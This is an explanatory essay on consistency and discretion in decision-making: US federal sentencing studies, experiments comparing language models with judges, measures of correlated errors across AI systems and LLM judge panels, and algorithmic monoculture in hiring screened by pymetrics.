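A stronger claim is that people are owed this attention even when a rule would produce better results on average. The US Supreme Court has held something similar about the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) it struck down the existing death penalty laws, largely because juries were imposing the sentence arbitrarily. Some states responded by making death sentences mandatory for certain murders. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) the Court rejected those laws too, because a mandatory sentence ignores the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime. Justice Harry Blackmun concluded in 1994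 that consistency and attention to the individual could not be reconciled, and that the death penalty should therefore end.

In *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, Corbo (2026) raises the same worry about AI. If many legal bodies adopt one system, he argues, they may all miss extenuating circumstances that don't fit its model. He also cites a recital in the EU's AI Act under which "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" in the courts.

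A judge who has the discretion to consider an unforeseen hardship can also be swayed by a defendant's looks. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites earlier research in which more attractive defendants received less severe outcomes. Discretion is therefore worth having only if deciders mostly use it for features that ought to count, and researchers can measure whether they do.

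### Federal sentencing as a test

Until the 1980s, US federal judges could usually choose any sentence up to the statutory maximum, and a parole board later decided when to release the prisoner. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created a commission to write guidelines, which took effect in 1987. A judge looks up the sentencing range in a table, with rows for the seriousness of the offence, from 1 to 43, and columns for the offender's criminal record, from I to VI. At level 20, the range is 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for someone with the worst record. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances.

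In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they let a judge raise the maximum sentence based on facts that the judge alone had found. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the sentencing range, but they can depart from it more freely.

Researchers can compare sentences from before and after these changes. Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over many cases each judge should see a similar mix. If their average sentences differ by more than chance would produce, the judges are the likely cause. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) used this method and found that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences was about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and about 11%, or 3.9 months, under the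 guidelines in 1988–93.

That is a real but modest improvement, and the percentages overstate it. The gap fell by about a third as a percentage of the average sentence but by only a fifth in months, which implies that the average sentence grew from roughly 29 months to 35. Critics complained that the guidelines made sentences uniformly severe. The guidelines may not be solely to blame, because Congress also passed long mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986.

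Crystal Yang (2014) studied sentences before and after *Booker* in the same way. While the guidelines were binding, a defendant who drew a relatively harsh judge received a sentence about 2.8 months longer than one who drew an average judge. After *Booker* made the guidelines advisory, the difference roughly doubled. Her figures don't continue the earlier series because they compare a harsh judge with an average one.

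Comparing averages also misses pattern noise. If one judge is harsh on drug crimes and lenient on fraud, and a colleague is the opposite, their averages could be identical. Judges therefore probably disagreed more than either study found.

### Racial gaps and the prosecutor's discretion

If judges use their discretion partly to favour white defendants, binding rules should narrow racial gaps and *Booker* should have widened them. The evidence conflicts. Yang (2015) found that black defendants received sentences almost two months longer than comparable white defendants after *Booker*, an increase equal to 4% of the average sentence. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013) found no evidence that the decision increased the gap. They followed cases from arrest to sentence and looked for a sudden change when the Court ruled, to avoid mistaking a longer trend for its effect.

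In a 2014 paper, Rehavi and Starr's main objection to earlier sentencing studies was that they started too late in the criminal process. Most compared defendants who had the same guideline range, but the range depends on the charge, and prosecutors choose the charge. If a prosecutor charges a black defendant more heavily than a white one for the same conduct, a study that compares people facing the same charge will miss it. Rehavi and Starr instead compared people arrested for the same crimes. Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer, and prosecutors' initial charges explained most of the gap. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times higher for black defendants.

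This supports the complaint that the guidelines moved discretion to prosecutors instead of removing it. Yang's 2014 study also found that prosecutors seemed to use mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge. A judge must sentence in open court, and a higher court can review the sentence, whereas a prosecutor can choose a charge in private. Moving the discretion therefore made some of the variation harder to see.

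An AI system that judges every file uniformly could have the same effect. If caseworkers choose which documents to upload or which box to tick, the differences between caseworkers will remain, but the system's final judgments will look excellent in an audit.

Cocaine sentencing shows what can happen when a bad rule is applied uniformly. Under a 1986 law, five grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum as 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the commission built this 100-to-1 ratio into the guidelines. Most crack defendants were black. A judge who applied the ratio treated like cases alike, as the law defined them. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could give a lower sentence because they disagreed with the ratio, and in 2010 Congress cut it to about 18 to 1. Some of the extra variation after *Booker* may therefore have come from some judges recognizing a bad rule while others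 kept applying it.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can test more directly how judges use their discretion by inventing a case and changing one feature at a time. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and didn't mention the defendant's character.

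*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares these 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools, who, unlike the judges, followed the law. When Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025), it behaved like the students. They also tried to make it behave more like the judges. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

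Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given to 61 federal judges. The judges had to choose which state's law applied. Under Wyoming's rule, it was the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard instead, which points to the state with the most significant relationship to the case, and the researchers took that to be the state where both parties lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

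| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The newest models did best, but the table doesn't measure consistency. A model that always chose the law of the place of the accident would be perfectly consistent and still score 50%, because it would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota.

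The judges probably weren't choosing at random, although their 52% also looks like the result of coin tosses. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that in two of the experiment's eight versions every judge followed the law. With seven or eight judges per version, coin tosses would rarely produce even one unanimous version like that. The judges may have preferred one state's law, or the result it led to, and the design can't separate the effect of that preference from the effect of the law being a rule or a standard.

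Posner defends the judges. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are also rigid, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experienced judges depart from the rules because they have learned when the rules produce injustice. These experiments are weak evidence for that view, though it may be true. The judges in the war crimes case responded to a feature that the researchers had chosen because it was irrelevant. In the accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy, so compassion for one of the parties doesn't seem to have drawn those judges away from the law.

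Posner also objects that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The war crimes experiment suggests the same is true of judges.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger comparison, covering about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash against laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them slightly less rigid. The models' decisions also varied far less than the people's.

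The person who writes the instructions can decide a class of cases with one line, much as a prosecutor's choice of charge can settle the sentence before the judge sees the file. The choice of model also matters. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls choosing a model "an exercise of legal judgment", because models differ on old disputes about when someone may break a contract.

Other studies give reason to doubt that every model is a strict formalist. *Assessing Cognitive Biases* tested five models and found that they favoured virtuous victims more than people do. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable. A court that wants a model to follow rules strictly would have to test that model on the kind of case it would handle.

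### A test for unwanted variation

An institution can start by asking whether it could give the person who got the worse outcome a reason for the difference. The reason would have to be true of the two cases, and one the institution would be willing to publish and apply to everyone. If the only honest explanation is that someone else handled the other case, the variation is unwanted.

In practice the test has five steps:

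1. Before looking at any results, list the features that may change the outcome and those that may not. Leave deciders a way to raise something nobody listed.
2. Change a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the decider, the defendant's charm or the wording. If outcomes change, that variation is unwanted.
3. Change a feature that should matter. If outcomes never change, the decider is consistent only because it ignores something relevant.
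4. Where deciders still disagree, ask each which feature made the difference, then give them other cases with and without it. Written reasons alone are poor evidence, as the war crimes experiment showed.
5. Decide whether that feature should count for everyone. If so, make sure every decider learns of it. If not, tell deciders to disregard it and check that they do.

A noise audit lacks the third step. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* makes a similar point by listing sensitivity as well as consistency among five qualities to look for in legal AI. The other three are accuracy, bias and persuasiveness.

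Applied to sentencing, the test gives different answers for differences that would look the same in an audit:

| Why two similar offenders get different sentences | Is the variation wanted? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is harsher in general | No | Narrow the range or review outlying sentences |
| Both offenders care for a disabled child, but only one judge found out | The leniency may be, but the difference isn't | Collect the information in every case |
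| One prosecutor brought a heavier charge for the same conduct | No, even if the judges are perfectly consistent | Audit charging as well as sentencing |
| One judge rejects the crack ratio | Not as a permanent arrangement | Reconsider the ratio for everyone |

The last row is the hardest. Two crack defendants shouldn't get different sentences because their judges disagree about drug policy, but making the dissenting judges conform would have been a mistake, because their disagreement was evidence that the rule was wrong. An institution that treats all such disagreement as noise will lose that evidence. It could instead record the objections and send them to whoever can change the rule. It would need to do this deliberately if it replaced the judges with a model that applies any ratio it is given.

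## Measuring whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

An institution that has replaced its staff with one AI system could bring back some disagreement by buying a second system from another vendor and having a person review every case where the two differ. That works only if the second system doesn't make the same mistakes. The two vendors may have trained their systems on much the same data or built them on the same foundation model, and even systems with nothing obvious in common can fail on the same cases. So the buyer has to measure how much their errors overlap.

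### Several measures of one overlap

In an invented test, systems A and B each answer 100 questions with four options per question. Each gets 80 right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 70 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 10 |

On six of the ten questions that both systems get wrong, they choose the same wrong option. Comparing their answers would not reveal those six mistakes. If the systems erred independently and chose among the wrong options at random, they would share only one or two wrong answers.

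A and B each fail on 20% of questions, so they would fail together on 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their failures were independent. They actually fail together on 10%. One measure, used by Bommasani and colleagues, divides the actual rate by the rate expected under independence, which gives 2.5 here.

An older measure, error consistency, counts how often the systems are both right or both wrong. It then expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess possible:

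**(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Two independent systems with 80% accuracy should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of questions. A and B agree in this way on 80%, which is 12 percentage points above the expected level out of a possible 32, so their score is 12/32, or 0.375.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Two models that got every question wrong in different ways would have a perfect score. Their metric, CAPA, uses the same formula but counts only matching answers as agreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions no longer look like complete opposites. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated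 Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

| Measure | Observed for A and B | Expected by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of joint failures | 10% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Error consistency | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| CAPA, using only each system's chosen answer | 76% | 65.3% | 0.31 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33.3% | none |

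When there are only two possible answers, such as accept and reject, two systems that are both wrong gave the same answer, so the last measure is always 100%. CAPA computed from chosen answers is then the same as error consistency. An employer auditing yes-or-no decisions can use either of the first two measures.

### The early studies

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data causes shared failures. They trained models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same records with models that each had their own records from the same population. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. An audit by race might also have missed it, because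 the ratio for racial groups stayed close to 1 even where the ratio for individuals was higher.

In their test of foundation models, image models trained from scratch on celebrity photographs surprisingly shared more failures than models built on CLIP, a common foundation model. The researchers suspected that CLIP's much broader training data had kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the photographs. If so, building models on a shared component can sometimes reduce the number of errors they have in common.

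These were laboratory models, whereas *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analyzed nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. It used records of the answers these systems gave on 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022, with three competing systems per dataset. On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The expected rates and ratios below are calculated from the failure rates in the study.

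| Task (dataset) | Failure rate of each system | Expected to fail with all three | Failed with all three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Sentiment of a text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

All three systems failed on only one spoken command recording in 500, compared with about one face in seven, even though the ratio for spoken commands is by far the highest. Very accurate systems can have a very high ratio because the expected rate is so close to zero. Anyone who publishes the ratio should also publish the observed rate.

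Improvements to the systems did little for the people whom every system failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system gained a net 303 correct answers on the sentiment dataset. It corrected its answers on 78 texts that both competitors got wrong, but it began to fail on 78 others that both got wrong, so the number of texts that all three systems failed stayed the same. Across all the improvements in the study, only 10% of the gain came on cases that the other systems failed, though such cases made up 27% of those where a system could have improved. No vendor would see this in its own results. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that vendors may not know that their systems all fail the same people.

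Human second opinions also overlap. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than those of two AI models. But the models' overlap depended on skin colour. The rate at which both models failed was 8.2% above what would be expected if their failures were independent for the darkest skin, and 1.5% below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin colour.

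All these systems are old, and neither study can say how much today's products overlap.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues compared language models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

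The vendor's name did not reliably predict these overlaps. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. On Helm, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5 points more matching. On Hugging Face, a shared company went with 7 points more matching and a shared basic design with 8, but higher accuracy with only about 1.

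Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several vendors may therefore end up with the models whose errors overlap most.

In a third test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 even between models from different companies. Errors in the human ratings may account for some of that correlation, because if a person rates a résumé too generously, every model that rates it correctly will seem to make the same error. A wrong answer key causes the same problem with multiple-choice questions, though the correct answer is usually less a matter of opinion than a candidate's fit.

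Overlap also distorts the results when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. An institution that audits one vendor's system with a similar one can therefore expect inflated marks.

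Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, reached a milder conclusion after testing 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found real similarity between models, but people were rarely excluded with no recourse. Changing the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's predictions.

Both findings can be true. Two models may share most of their mistakes, while at least one model out of 50 often gets the case right. The second finding is more reassuring for people whose cases are judged by many different models. Someone who applies to four employers gets little benefit from a more accurate model that none of them uses.

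### How many opinions a panel is worth

Some institutions go further and let several models vote. If the models' errors are correlated, the panel is worth fewer independent votes than it has members. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number:

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between the errors of two models. Nine models count as nine votes when r is 0, but as only one vote when r is 1.

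*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. Adding models of the same kind would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

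*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) confirmed this with a larger panel. On three sets of questions about what follows from a text, 32 models were worth about two votes when the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong. But people disagree about many of these questions, so the researchers also compared the spread of the models' answers with that of human answers, and found that the panel did about as well as two to four people chosen at random. By a third standard, based on how much the models' departures from the human answers varied, the panel was worth four to six and a half people. A vendor could honestly quote any of these numbers as the panel's "size", so a buyer should ask which standard was used.

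Small models estimating rough quantities did even worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors, so 30 estimates from different models are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, which again suggests that brand names are a poor guide to independence. To check whether a faulty answer key was to blame, the study removed the 5.5% of items it had flagged as possibly mislabelled, but this changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

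### A judge with a different design

These models may overlap because they are all built to write text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two systems of a different kind, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Both mark work against a list of criteria by giving a probability for each permitted mark, and neither writes an explanation. The paper compared them with three current language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on material that people had already marked, including essays and chatbot replies.

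One test used Jev's 12 most confident wrong marks from each of seven sets of material. Of the 252 marks the three language models gave on these items, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's mistake. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, the share was 86.5%.

The baseline for this comparison is stricter than multiplying error rates. If every judge is a little harsh, they will often give the same low mark without sharing any deeper blind spot. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore measured how often each language model gave that same wrong mark to other items with the same criterion and human mark. This baseline predicts an overlap of 50.3% for Jev's mistakes and 47.9% for the Decider's, so general harshness could account for only a little over half of the observed overlap. More expensive models from the same three vendors still repeated about 95% of Jev's mistakes.

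Essays by language learners were an exception, because on them the language models repeated the Decider's confident mistakes no more often than the baseline predicts. Of Jev's 72 confident mistakes on material with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Some of these may be defensible marks, or may have occurred because the written criteria left out conventions that the raters knew. Shared mistakes of this kind would still be a problem for an institution that wanted to follow its raters, because a second system would repeat the first one's departures from their practice.

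A common way to save money is to let a cheap system decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a better one. This cut costs here, but when the second system was one of the three cheaper language models, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence cutoff chosen in hindsight. The cheap system's confident mistakes were never sent to the second system, which would probably have made them too.

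### Are the systems alike, or are the questions hard?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the evidence for excess agreement between AI models could be explained by the difficulty of the questions. Similarly, two students may both fail the hardest question in an exam without having had the same teacher.

Systems A and B, which agreed on 80 of 100 questions, illustrate it. The simple baseline of 68% assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that half are easy, so that both systems always get them right, and that each has a 60% chance on the other half. Each system's overall accuracy is still 80%. Independent systems would agree on all the easy questions and on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the hard ones, which makes 76% overall. Most of the excess has gone. A different division of the questions makes it negative:

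| Assumption about the questions | Agreement expected | A and B's 80% is |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 68% | 12 points above |
| 50 easy, and 50 with a 60% chance of success | 76% | 4 points above |
| 70 easy, and 30 with a one-in-three chance of success | 87% | 7 points below |

All three assumptions fit the systems' accuracy. The last one labels as easy the 70 questions that both systems got right. An analyst who has only A's and B's answers can't rule this out, because they can't tell a hard question from one on which A and B share a blind spot.

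Jo and colleagues made the adjustment with a model from educational testing, called item response theory. It estimates the probability that a system answers a question correctly as

**Φ(a × θ + d)**

where θ is the system's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains after this adjustment counts as excess agreement. They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

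Their next experiment shows why this isn't conclusive. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, although the models probably share much of their design and training. The procedure had treated the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong as hard. As the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simple type of model, that predicted people's incomes. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when all the available systems make them.

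They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide on other grounds what the baseline should be allowed to explain. For the Hugging Face leaderboard, they concluded that some of the similarity was real, because the models fell into two groups that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at. They could not tell whether any of the similarity on HELM was real.

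Toups and colleagues had considered difficulty but deliberately kept the simple baseline, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person. Their evidence on whether difficulty explains shared failures is mixed. On skin photographs that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the two AI models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent, so difficulty seems to explain much of the overlap there. But in the test of facial emotions, all three commercial systems got some images wrong even though nearly all the human annotators agreed about them.

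How much this dispute matters depends on why someone is measuring. A buyer who wants a second system to catch the first one's mistakes needs to know how many it would catch, and that number doesn't depend on whether the shared mistakes come from hard cases or from similar systems. A person whom every system fails is no better off because the case was hard, especially if a human would have judged it correctly. But the cause matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to blame shared suppliers or shared training data, because breaking up the suppliers won't prevent mistakes that come from hard cases.

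### A procedure for testing overlap

The guidelines that Jo and colleagues give researchers can be adapted for an institution that is choosing or auditing AI systems:

1. **Choose a baseline before looking at the results.** Write down what the measurement is for and which kinds of agreement count as innocent. To find out whether AI would make shared errors worse, use the present staff as the baseline and give them the same cases. To find out whether a common supplier is to blame, allow for difficulty. Have several people check the correct answers first, since errors in the key look like errors that every system shares.
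2. **Widen the set of models.** Include systems from other developers, openly available models, a simple statistical rule and some human judges, even if the institution would never use them. They help to separate hard cases from shared blind spots. When estimating how hard a case is for a pair of systems, leave that pair out of the estimate.
3. **Report several baselines.** Give the raw number of cases that every system got wrong, then the excess over the simple baseline and over one that allows for difficulty. If the excess survives both, the claim that the systems err alike is fairly safe. If it disappears under the second, read the shared failures one by one and check whether people, or systems from outside the group, got them right.

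Such a report would state that A and B failed on the same 10 of 100 questions, while the simple baseline predicts 4 shared failures and the half-easy, half-hard baseline predicts 8. It would also note that comparing A with B would miss six of A's 20 mistakes.

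## Finding out who is rejected everywhere, and whether it wrongs them

If two firms' screening systems wrongly reject the same 10 of 100 applicants, those 10 gain nothing by applying to both firms. Hedden and Raghavan recall the case of Kyle Behm, from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. One employer after another turned him down, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition. That looks unjust, but it would also have been unjust if only one firm had done it. The harder question is whether repeated rejection can wrong a person when no single rejection does.

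### From one bad decision to a thousand

Creel and Hellman think it can. Their argument, using a lender as the example, has five steps:

1. A lender's decision is arbitrary if the lender's method serves its own aims badly. A single mistake doesn't prove this, since every method makes some. The evidence available to the lender has to suggest that the method works badly overall.
2. One arbitrary refusal doesn't wrong the borrower, because the lender doesn't owe it to her to pursue its own profits efficiently.
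3. When many lenders use the same method, or train different methods on the same data, she loses access to most of the loans she could have had.
4. Losing so many opportunities in an important part of life is a serious harm, so it needs a justification.
5. A method that doesn't even serve the lenders' own aims has no such justification.

The second step has exceptions. A single rejection can wrong someone if the employer promised to use other criteria or rejected her because of her race. Creel and Hellman also treat criminal justice separately, because defendants have other rights that rule out arbitrary treatment.

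The third step is realistic because machine learning systems can learn accidental patterns in their data. If the few Williams College graduates in a training set all happened to be terrible employees, a system trained on it might reject every later applicant from Williams, and so might a rival system trained on the same records. Similarly, a system that seemed to recognise pneumonia in lung scans had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which ambulance scanners stamped on their images, and patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance.

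Creel and Hellman defend the fourth step only briefly. They point out that many moral theories would object to such exclusion, for instance because it leaves people with too little freedom or puts them at the bottom of a social hierarchy. A full defence, they say, would take another article or a book. They add that the harm is worse when more of the sector is closed and when the good is more important.

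Their conclusion also applies to methods that work well. Profit gives a firm some justification for using a screening tool, but perhaps not enough to shut a person out of nearly every job in a sector. The justification is weakest when another tool would do just as well. In one of their examples, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model recommends all ten except Juan, and another recommends all ten except Alice. Each model is wrong about one person in 1,000, so a firm has no reason to prefer either. If every firm happens to choose the first, Juan gets no recommendations, and the firms do no better than if some had chosen the second.

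Creel has since developed the argument in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan summarise. She draws on the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds roughly that an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. In her view, the people whom a monoculture shuts out could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion and not just shift it onto others. As an alternative, she favours adding some randomness to each firm's screening. In the abstract of a talk for MIT's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), she asks whether the unfairness depends on a link with bias. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues in the manuscript that it doesn't, because the harm is more than a form of discrimination.

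The complaint can also rest on equality of opportunity. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, argue that the urgent task is to relieve severe bottlenecks, the narrow points that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. On this view, a shared screening tool can be objectionable even if each employer has a good reason to use it.

### One vendor and 156 employers

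To measure how often the same person is rejected everywhere, researchers need records that follow applicants across employers, which employers rarely have. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses such records from a vendor, pymetrics, which had no veto over the research. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

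Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics took the results of at least 50 people already doing the job and trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers treat a score below 0.5 as "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. The researchers count these as rejections because each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at the ones pymetrics didn't recommend.

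Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the rates would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used a more exact baseline, based on the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to, and the share of people rejected everywhere was significantly higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

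About 84% of applicants applied only once, and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 20 people. The 10% figure is more reliable because it represents roughly 3,600 people.

The researchers found 42 models that were each used by more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers with at least one model in common. But very few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so this explains little of the excess. A more likely cause is that different models used the same game results, because pymetrics saved each person's results and reused them for 330 days. If someone played badly because of a fever, those results could hurt their applications to other employers throughout that period.

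The researchers also worked out what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Since nobody applies for every job, they then limited each person's options to models that had also judged people with overlapping applications, about 145 models on average. When they drew applications at random from these, each person needed 25 applications for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

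That 0.1% is an average, and some people would need to send many more applications. Someone whom only 52 of the 495 models recommend would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation from 25 applications screened by randomly chosen models. Even a recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter.

### The comparison with test applications

The researchers compared these results with the largest earlier study of first-round hiring decisions, in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which got callbacks. In those data, the rates of universal rejection differed from the independence baseline by no more than chance would produce, across all numbers of applications. Among invented applicants with 12 applications, for example, the baseline predicted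 that 3.7% would get no callbacks, and 4.7% got none. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of having one provider assess everyone.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, apart from the characteristics they were testing, such as race and age. Real applicants differ much more, and employers who judge separately will often reject the same weak ones. Suppose half of all applicants are weak and half are strong, and each employer independently rejects 70% of the weak and 14% of the strong. Each employer then rejects 42% overall, so the simple baseline predicts that about 3% of people who apply to four employers will be rejected by all of them, but the true figure would be 12%. The 10% at pymetrics could therefore have arisen without a common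 vendor, although the vendor probably contributed, given the reuse of game results.

The absolute rates were also similar. Of the invented applicants with ten applications, 3.2% heard from nobody, compared with 4% who got no recommendation at pymetrics. The pymetrics rate is more surprising because its models approved more than half of applications, while only about a quarter of the invented applications led to a callback. But real applicants whom pymetrics recommended still had to impress the employer, so the share who never heard back was probably well above 4%.

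A better test would follow real people who apply to some employers that share a vendor and to others that don't. If the same person's results match more closely among the employers that share a vendor than between those employers and the others, differences between applicants can't easily explain the pattern.

### What the hiring data can answer

The pymetrics data measure systemic rejection, and only across the positions that pymetrics screened. They show that the same people kept failing more often than they would have if the decisions had been independent. They don't show systemic exclusion, because a person whom pymetrics never recommended may have found work through an employer that didn't use it. They also don't show what recruiters did with the recommendations, or whether the people rejected everywhere would have been good at the jobs. Some may have been poor candidates for all ten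 positions, so the study doesn't establish that they were treated wrongly.

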